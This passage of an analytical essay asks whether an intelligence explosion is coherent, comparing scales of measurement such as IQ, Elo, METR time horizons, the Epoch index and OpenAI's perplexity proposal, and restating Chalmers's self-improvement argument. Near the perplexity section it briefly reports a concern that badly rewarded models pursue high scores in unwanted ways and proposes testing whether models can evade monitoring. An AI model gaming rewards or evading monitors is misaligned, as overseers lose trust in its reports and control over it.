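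Chollet also argues that if intelligence were so powerful, people with extremely high IQs would live lives far outside the normal range and solve problems that had seemed impossible, which on the whole they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak largely agrees, and mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose later life was rather sad. Yudkowsky objects that human brains are all very similar, and that the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that no human could walk on the Moon. His objection seems right. The differences between people are too small to tell us much about what a very different mind could do, so they can't show that it could do a great deal either.

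#### Who designs the machines

Chollet points out that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. He says one person clearly can't do this in a lifetime, because otherwise one of the billions of people who have lived would have done it. He says civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself.

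A commenter in an online discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that the same argument would count against solving any unsolved problem. That is a good objection to inferring "nobody can" from "nobody has", but Chollet has still found a gap in Good's argument. Good's machine surpasses every individual person at designing machines, but it takes thousands of people, using other people's chips, software and mathematics, to design AI systems. A machine slightly better than the best AI researcher would be one more very good researcher, and would not necessarily be able to build its own successor.

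Yudkowsky thinks that a single AI could outperform all of civilisation if its brain were larger and faster than ours and specialised in programming. He cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of players who chose their moves together on an online forum. This is weak evidence, because extra people help little in choosing a single move, while in research they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time. A simpler way to close the gap between one machine and civilisation is to run many copies of the machine. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard at the start, requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Either way, the loop is still possible, but it may begin later than Good's wording suggests.

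Chollet believes that civilisation has long been improving itself and that the result is only steady progress, which AI will not change much. Barak disagrees, saying that scientific progress has been accelerating because people use science to do more science. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expects this to continue, mainly through better tools and better understanding, and doesn't think it depends on anyone simulating a population of geniuses. On this view, progress could become very fast without any one mind becoming much more intelligent.

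#### Intelligence and techne

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, including with the help of technology. The improvement in Barak's account is in techne. Over recorded history, human techne has increased enormously with little change in human intelligence. A modern astronomer, for example, is probably no more intelligent than Ptolemy was, but has a telescope, a computer and a library.

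They also say that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that if machines overtake us in techne, this will probably be a long process rather than an explosion, so human organisations could keep AI under control. A wide range would plausibly take longer to cross, since a machine might pass people who have poor tools long before it passes a well-equipped laboratory.

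But the width of the range doesn't determine how quickly a machine crosses it. On its first day, a program can start using all the software and published papers its owners give it, whereas a person needs years of training. Laboratories and chip factories, though, take a long time to build.

The distinction is also harder to draw for machines. A calculator is clearly outside a person's brain, but if an AI system writes a better search program and then uses it in all its later work, one could call the program a tool or a new part of the system. Two people could agree on everything that happened, and the one who calls the program a tool would see an explosion of techne while the one who calls it part of the system would see an explosion of intelligence.

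The idea of an intelligence explosion still makes sense if intelligence depends on tools and surroundings, but this dependence limits where an explosion could occur. A brilliant program on a computer cut off from the world would soon run out of things to improve. An explosion would be most likely in fields where machines can make their own tools and test their own ideas, and slower where they had to wait for a factory or a clinical trial.

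### Relative to a comparison group

"Intelligent" may also be a word like "tall", which compares someone with a group. IQ and g scores make this kind of comparison. If all intelligence is relative to a group, machines that improve together, like the models that all tripled their test scores, never become more intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. He plays poorly compared with the best computers, and they conclude that humans in general are bad at chess.

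This is a fair point about the word "good", but it doesn't apply to "better". A computer that beats Carlsen is better at chess than he is, whatever the rest of humanity can do. Similarly, a child can be tall for a six-year-old and short for a basketball player, but whether she is taller than her brother doesn't depend on any group. The argument for an explosion needs only direct comparisons between one machine and the next.

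Some benefits of intelligence are relative, such as winning lawsuits or making money on the stock market. If everyone's machines improved equally, no one would win more often than before, but everyone could still have better medicines.

#### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general or only seems so to humans. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called human intelligence "quite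 specialized" and "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, but he argued that brains are "extremely general", since in theory a system with their kind of architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the brain and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation.

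They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said "we suck" at it because we lack the memory and speed to explore enough possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered Hassabis two months later. They wrote that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are certainly right about the numbers. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for answering yes or no from ten yes-or-no facts, a number with more than 300 digits, and no brain could hold more than a minute fraction of them. But almost all these rules are arbitrary lists of answers that no one would want to learn, so our inability to learn them limits us only in the sense that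 the no-free-lunch theorem does.

Hassabis seems to be talking mostly about what a brain could learn in principle, and LeCun about what it can do well in practice. The idea of an intelligence explosion needs a meaning closer to LeCun's, because generality in the Turing-machine sense can't increase from one generation of machines to the next. Even a home computer from the 1980s could carry out any computation if it had unlimited time and memory.

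In one respect, LeCun's view supports the idea of an explosion, though it may sound like an objection. If humans only seem general because we don't notice our own blind spots, there is no reason to think machines have to stop anywhere near our level. He attributes our weakness at chess to a shortage of two things that machines could have more of. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning systems that can learn to outdo humans at anything we do and can also learn useful tasks that we can't do at all. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

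They expect specialists to do best, and they don't think the AI that predicts protein structures should also fold laundry. This changes what an explosion might look like, because no single machine would have to be better than us at everything. A machine that specialised in AI research could build a better AI researcher, as well as specialists in protein folding, law and engineering. Together, these machines could surpass people in every field, even if each was bad at most things.

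## Whether intelligence can be measured on a scale that allows an explosion

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank machines by intelligence, the ranking alone couldn't show an explosion. In an explosion, the total gain has to be large and, in most versions, each gain has to be larger than the last. These are claims about amounts, and whether they mean anything depends on the type of scale.

### Order, distance and amount

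An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, shows only which of two things ranks higher, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 °C is the same rise as going from 20 to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so one object can be twice as heavy as another.

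To say that intelligence is accelerating, one needs at least an interval scale, because later gains have to be bigger than earlier ones. To say that it is growing exponentially, in the usual sense of rising by the same percentage each year, one needs a ratio scale. Here are three ways to number the same four machines, each more intelligent than the one before:

| Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent growth |
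|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Exponential |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Steady |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | Slowing down, never reaching 2 |

The middle row has the constant gain δ that Chalmers's argument needs, and the bottom row has the shrinking gains in McDermott's objection. If we know only the order of the machines, we can't say that one row is right and the others are wrong.

Even on a ratio scale, "growth rate" can mean two things. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, which treats going from 1 to 2 as the same as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, which treats it as the same as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. It can also be slow, since intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. Most writers on the explosion have something faster in mind. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles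 in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures make sense only on a ratio scale, and no test of general intelligence in use provides one.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a newsletter essay from December 2026, finds the same gap in well-known predictions about AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", which presupposes a scale with equal steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a clever high school student, then extrapolated to human-level AI by 2027. School years put children in order, but the step from preschool to elementary school may not be the same size as the next one. The essay concludes that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence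 comes in quantities. That may be true so far, but it doesn't show that the quantity can't exist, since people could tell hot from cold long before anyone had a temperature scale.

### What an IQ of 10,000 would mean

IQ scores are ranks rather than amounts. Test designers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results and convert each rank to a score, so that the scores form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 6 has an IQ of at least 115, one in 44 has at least 130, and one in 8 billion has at least 195. An IQ of 195 therefore corresponds to the top-ranked person in the world, and no test could check much higher scores, because there is nobody to rank.

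Someone with an IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve, that is one person in a population whose size has over 94,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A population that large couldn't exist, so the phrase "a machine with an IQ of 10,000" doesn't describe any machine.

The same goes for smaller numbers when people treat them as amounts. A person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, and the step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because the test designers spaced the scores that way. Chalmers's estimate that three more centuries of the Flynn effect would add 90 points is meaningful, but only as a rank. It means that the average person would do as well on the tests as the best eight or so people alive today. We can't infer from this how much more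 such people could discover or build. Likewise, if a machine outscored everyone, its IQ would show that it was ahead but not by how much.

### Chess ratings

Chess has a better scale. A player's Elo rating is calculated from the results of games, and the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to their odds of winning. Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. The same lead means the same odds whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, so Elo is an interval scale.

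Ord points out that Elo is just the logarithm of a more basic measure, a player's strength. If one player has ten times the strength of another, the odds of winning are 10 to 1. Suppose that a chess program starts with a rating of 2,000 and gains 100 points every year:

| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 |
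| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow by 78% a year. Both columns describe the same games and have a clear meaning. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is best described as linear or exponential.

Chess poses a different problem from IQ. A player's skill can be measured as an amount, and anyone can check the measurement by playing more games. But there are two natural scales for that amount, and whether there is an explosion depends on which one we plot.

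### Linear gains from exponential computing

How intelligence is measured matters for one of Thorstad's main arguments. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of five fields that depend on computers: chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, so even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

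The survey measured performance in chess and Go in Elo, so the gains would have been exponential if it had used the odds of winning. Those odds meet Thorstad's challenge to his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential increases. But this doesn't prove his opponents right, because choosing the odds over the rating in order to get an exponential curve assumes the result. Thorstad's argument is stronger where people care about the units themselves. If forecasts become reliable one day further ahead every decade, a farmer gets one more day of warning each decade, whatever scale is used to measure the improvement.

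Altman agrees with Thorstad about the basic pattern. In a passage quoted in Notes from the Circus, he says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so exponentially growing resources would produce only steady gains. He is optimistic because he thinks each equal step is worth far more than the last. One could just as well use a scale that measures intelligence by this value, and on that scale intelligence itself would explode.

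Thorstad also argues from computer chips. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. But that reaction is hard to interpret without a unit of intelligence. The same growth can be described as 25 doublings, and a rise of 25 steps since 1972 sounds quite modest.

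Thorstad's main point is that people who talk about such multiples should explain what they are multiples of and why so much should follow from them, which is hard to do. He mentions two AI researchers who set their minimum target for superintelligence at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Computer hardware has already improved by more than seven orders of magnitude, and for most of that period computers could not hold a conversation. A defender could reply that computers started from almost nothing, and that a thousandfold gain from the human level would be quite different. That may well be true, but showing it requires some knowledge of what machines at each level can do, which the multiple alone does not provide.

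### Growth that looks the same on many scales

Some claims about growth don't depend so much on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one of them grows without bound, the other does too. Elo ratings and playing strength are similar in this sense, because as the strength rises towards infinity, so does its logarithm. He proves that similar measures always agree about singular growth, which is growth that would pass every finite level before some fixed date. Suppose that a machine's score is 1 divided by the number of years left before such a date:

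| Time left | Score | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a year | 10 | 1 |
| A hundredth of a year | 100 | 2 |
| A millionth of a year | 1,000,000 | 6 |

The logarithm grows much more slowly, but it also passes every level before the date. It reaches 50, for example, when the score reaches 1 followed by 50 zeros, which happens before the date. Someone who found singular growth on one of these scales would therefore find it on the other too.

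Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular doesn't have this advantage. Suppose a score goes from 1 to 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in successive years. Its yearly multiplier rises from 2 to 8, 32 and 128, so it is growing faster than it would at any fixed percentage rate. If we count doublings instead, the scores are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. These are the square numbers, which in the long run grow much more slowly than an exponential. An "exponential" or "super-exponential" rise in intelligence therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale, while a singular rise keeps its meaning across a family of scales.

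Ord's result is helpful for theory, including his own theorem about how quickly each round of a self-improvement loop has to shorten, but it is less helpful for real machines. Only growth that reaches infinity remains an explosion under every rescaling. If growth stops at some finite level, there is always a rescaling that turns the curve up to that point into a straight line. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will rise to infinity, and he expects the equations to stop fitting before then.

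### Scores that have a ceiling

Some measures aren't similar in Ord's sense, usually because one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives an example in which the choice between two such measures decides whether there is an explosion. A perfect chess program has an intelligence of 1, and the best program available at each time *t* before time 1 has an intelligence of *t*. On this measure, intelligence rises steadily and stops at 1. If we measure it by 1/(1 − *t*) instead, it goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, although the programs play exactly the same chess.

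Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores *t* + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one that scores *t*, wherever they are on the scale. The other scale isn't just a mathematical trick, though. If *t* is the share of moves that a program gets right, then 1/(1 − *t*) is the average number of moves per mistake. Engineers use a measure of this type, called mean time between failures, for all sorts of machines:

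| Share of tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure | Chance of doing 1,000 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100% | Infinite | 100% |

Ord uses the same pair of measures to explain what he calls a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The equations Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 to describe a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and not from the black hole. Similarly, a machine's mean time between failures may rise to infinity by some date simply because its reliability reaches 100% on that date.

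Which scale is better depends on the task. For a machine that answers single questions, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy hardly matters. But for one that must get a thousand steps right in a row, the same change raises the chance of success from almost zero to more than a third. Hutter allows that among near-perfect machines, a tiny lead could decide which of them survive. So a mind's intelligence could approach a ceiling while its effects on the world still grew explosively.

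### Time horizons

Perhaps the most famous measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from the Berkeley research group METR. It is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where the length of a task is the time it takes a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
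| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

Hours have a true zero, so a 12-hour horizon is four times as long as a 3-hour one, but that doesn't mean Claude Opus 4.6 was four times as intelligent as GPT-5. The 2025 forum post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that longer tasks also tend to be harder. A short task may be a web search, while a long one may involve programming a machine-learning system, which takes specialised knowledge. The horizon therefore measures a mix of persistence, knowledge and problem-solving, in proportions that change along the scale.

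Ord compares the time horizon to mean time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks of any length that resemble those in the test. It might still be unable to learn from experience, or need far more examples than a person does. Another model could also surpass it by solving harder problems or using much less computation. If the horizon rose rapidly to infinity, this could therefore be a coordinate singularity, an infinity produced by the choice of scale, and not an intelligence explosion.

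Measurement error is another, more ordinary problem. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. If we take GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours as exact, the 12-hour estimate means that the horizon doubled every three months. At 5 hours it would have doubled only about every eight months, and at 66 hours, every six weeks. Between o1 and GPT-5 it had doubled roughly every four months, so progress could have slowed by half or become nearly three times as fast. Lee concluded that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's later work has the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to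 measure".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, which places both models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model's expected result on a benchmark depends on how far its ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. If some models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results link the two, which makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test.

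The index works much like Elo, with benchmarks as the opponents. In the usual form of the method, gaining a given number of points multiplies the odds of answering a question correctly by a fixed factor. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more capability than a score of 100, but comparisons between gains are meaningful.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on the index rose 90% faster than before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but by 40% and from October 2024. METR later investigated progress inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3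 times.

All these figures assume that a point near the top of the scale is worth as much as one lower down. Linking the benchmarks gives that assumption some support, but only to a limited extent. Older benchmarks tested abilities such as general knowledge, and newer ones test long programming jobs, so a point gained in 2026 may reflect a different ability from a point gained in 2023. Two quite different scales both showed an acceleration in 2024, which is somewhat reassuring, but its size differed between them. "Twice as fast" should therefore be read as "twice as fast on this index" unless other measures show the same increase.

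### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a much simpler measure, perplexity, alongside other tests to decide when AI development should pause. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and describes perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ".

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as someone guessing the result of a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

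OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On the company's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason step by step. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree not to pass certain levels until they can better understand and monitor their models.

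Models have mastered one benchmark after another, but loss can still measure their progress, and researchers have been able to use the same basic measure since GPT-2. Loss has a true zero, which would mean predicting every token with certainty. No model can reach it because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Pachocki says that as models approach this lower limit, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger increases in intelligence.

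How one should read his numbers depends heavily on where the floor is. If it is at 0.50, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable errors. If it is at 0.65, the same step removed 58%. This is like Hutter's chess program, except that here we don't know the best possible score. A graph of loss can therefore flatten out while intelligence rises faster than ever on some other reasonable scale.

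Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as programming and solving scientific problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, lists the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

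| Model | Loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, though o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and the second-lowest score. Rescaling can change the distances between models but not their order, so no rescaling could make these two measures agree.

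Kaplan also thinks a limit would make loss a worse measure. Companies could stay within it by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, models may learn to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and inspections by outside auditors.

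The two companies' figures can't be compared directly either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each lab uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even the shapes may not be comparable, because that requires a given drop in loss on one dataset to always go with a proportional drop on the other, and nobody has shown this for OpenAI's code and Anthropic's data.

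Different measures also show progress speeding up at different times. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply in 2026. Growth in both the Epoch index and the time horizon had already sped up in 2024, when reasoning models were arriving. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. But even if every number is accurate, someone who watched only the loss would have seen almost no progress while models' time horizons on METR's tasks grew from minutes to hours.

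A limit only has to sort models into those above it and those below it, so an ordinal scale is enough, and it doesn't need an interval or ratio scale. Altman and Brockman's wider aim of controlling how far AI gets ahead of people requires measuring the distance between a model and a person. People could try to guess the next token in OpenAI's code, but their results would be a poor measure of their intelligence. A limit also needs the models to be in the right order. If OpenAI had set one at a loss of 0.88, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, even though o3 was better at almost everything that Kaplan's index covers.

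## Restating the argument without the word "intelligence"

Chalmers knew that some people would reject his argument because they doubted that there was such a thing as intelligence. So he wrote a second version that replaces intelligence with two abilities he called G and H. G is an ability that helps a machine build machines with more of it. His example was programming, and today the obvious candidate is skill at AI research. H is any ability that people care about, such as doing science or winning wars. H has to rise when G rises, but it doesn't have to help with building machines.

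In the original argument, intelligence had to be both G and H. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter enormously. This is even clearer in the second version, because H can be as human-centred as one likes.

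### The premises and the proof

Chalmers gives every system a positive number for its G and another for its H. A third number, G′, is the highest G of any machine that the system could build. If G is skill at AI research, a machine's G′ is the skill of the best AI researcher it could build. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), complained that believers in an explosion confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Treating G and G′ as separate quantities avoids this confusion, but the argument then needs a premise that connects them.

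There are two kinds of connection, one much stronger than the other:

- G strictly tracks H if H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b). In words, a machine with 10% more G than another has at least 10% more H.
- G loosely tracks H if for every level *y* there is a level *x* such that any machine with G above *x* has H above *y*. In words, enough G always brings as much H as one likes, though a little more H may take a great deal more G.

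The argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying. Humans can build a machine with more G than they have, so G′(humans) > G(humans), and G strictly tracks G′ from humans through the whole line of ever better machines that follows.
2. G loosely tracks H in the same line.

The conclusion is that, if there are no defeaters, there will be machines with G and H far above human levels. The second half of premise 1 is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence.

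To see why the conclusion follows, suppose humans build a machine, AI₁, with 10% more G than they have. By strict tracking, the best machine that AI₁ can build has at least 10% more G than the best that humans can build. The best that humans can build has at least as much G as AI₁, which they built. So AI₁ can build a machine, AI₂, with at least 10% more G than itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors, so the *n*th machine has at least 1.1ⁿ times as much G as humans. G therefore eventually passes any level, and by premise 2 so does H.

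If each generation raises G by 10%, G first exceeds 100 times the human level after 49 generations. If a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, it would take 73 generations. The premises have to hold only for that long, and only for one type of machine that can keep building better machines of the same type, so the fact that nothing grows forever is not an objection to the argument.

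It would be an objection if the gains shrank quickly. Here are three possible series, with the human level of G set at 1:

| Gain in successive generations | G after 10 generations | G after 49 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 2.59 | 107 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 1.33 | 1.55 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The bottom row is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which G never rises more than about 21% above the human level. In the middle row, each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number. These gains add up without limit, which Ord proves is necessary for singular growth, but G takes more than 600 generations to double. Growth can therefore be unlimited in theory and still be far too slow to count as an explosion.

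Chalmers calls the ways premise 1 could fail "structural obstacles". Humans might be close to an upper limit, they might be unable to take the first step, or the gains might shrink. He thinks shrinking gains are perhaps the most serious obstacle. He also considers the worry that a series of small improvements could end at a design that no small change would improve. He answers that designers can sometimes see a better design that small improvements wouldn't reach and go straight to it.

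### Whether G has to come in amounts

Strict tracking compares ratios, so G needs a ratio scale. Chalmers defines a measure of an ability as any set of numbers that gives the abler of two systems the higher number, and adds in brackets that one might also want the numbers to reflect degrees of the ability. The argument needs this addition. Suppose each machine in a series builds one with twice its own G, so that they score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Strict tracking holds, because a machine with twice as much G builds a successor with twice as much. Now give the same machines the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, which rank them in the same order. Strict tracking fails, because the third machine has 50% more G than the second, but its successor has only 33% more than the second's successor.

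If the argument assumes only that each machine outranks its maker, the conclusion no longer follows. If the machines score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, each one builds a better one, but none reaches 1. If outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts took a score of 1, the series would improve forever without producing a machine that could do it. Rescoring the machines wouldn't help, because a machine that ranks above the whole series would still rank above it under any scoring that keeps the same order.

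The second version still needs amounts, but a unit is easier to find for something narrow than for intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can train a model to the same level with half the computation. Algorithmic efficiency has a true zero. By one simple version of the measure, based on the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

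In their model, higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive, which raises efficiency further. Capability has no natural unit, but it is only an intermediate step in the loop, so its unit cancels out. Suppose that doubling efficiency adds 4 points of capability, and each point makes research 5% more productive. If someone redefines a point to be half as large, doubling efficiency adds 8 points, each worth about 2.5%, and the total effect on research is the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats its capability variable as a local coordinate for research ability, not as a universal measure of intelligence.

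Another approach compares each machine directly with its maker. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts an improvement as recursive if the new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its maker, or a greater one with the same resources. Work is easy to measure, but someone still has to judge whether two improvements from different starting points are comparable.

With a unit like these, both premises of the second version are claims about what machines can build, and experiments could show that either is false. The second version therefore answers the complaint that an intelligence explosion is meaningless because nobody can define intelligence.

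### Turing and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers offers little direct support for the proportionality thesis. He expects that machines with 10% more ability would make all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next gain would be much larger than 10%. As evidence, he says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing helped invent the computer and the average human designed nothing important.

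Thorstad objects that this is a single observation, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then but deny that it would hold through a long run of self-improvement. Chalmers partly answers this by explicitly limiting the thesis to a certain class of machines and a certain number of generations. But with gains of 10% per generation, the thesis still has to hold about 49 times in a row, and Turing is at most one example of it holding.

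Thorstad also objects that the example switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines. The obvious reply is to let G be design ability instead of intelligence. Thorstad considers this reply but argues that the example still fails, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

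He is right on both points. A computer that can't design computers is not evidence about G′. And if we judge people's design ability by what they design, Turing's was enormous. Large differences in ability would then go with large differences in results, but only because we had measured ability by results.

Chalmers had already conceded a good deal before Thorstad wrote. In his 2012 reply, he calls the proportionality thesis "the key issue", regrets that none of his commentators focused on it, and says he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He adds that even if the algorithms were close to their limit, greater speed and numbers could produce a being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. That may be true, but it is a separate argument that doesn't support the proportionality thesis.

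Thorstad also mentions as evidence the "scaling laws" that relate a language model's loss to its size, its training data and the computation used. He notes that the leading versions fall short of the proportionality that Chalmers needs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the laws describe what a model gains from more inputs, whereas the thesis is about what a better designer can build.

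Cunningham and colleagues come closer to testing the thesis itself. They estimate that, with no extra researchers or chips, progress would speed up by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research more than 15% more productive. Below 15%, the percentage gains would shrink over time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

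So the thesis was probably false for AI research over this period. But the estimate is very rough, and its authors believe the gain per point has been rising.

### Whether other abilities follow

Even if G explodes, H may not. Chalmers calls this a "correlation obstacle" and gives the example of machines that become far better at programming without becoming better at solving social problems or making peace. He regards the strength of the correlations as an open question. It is also a separate question for each H, and he finds a link between G and the ability to do science more plausible than one between G and happiness.

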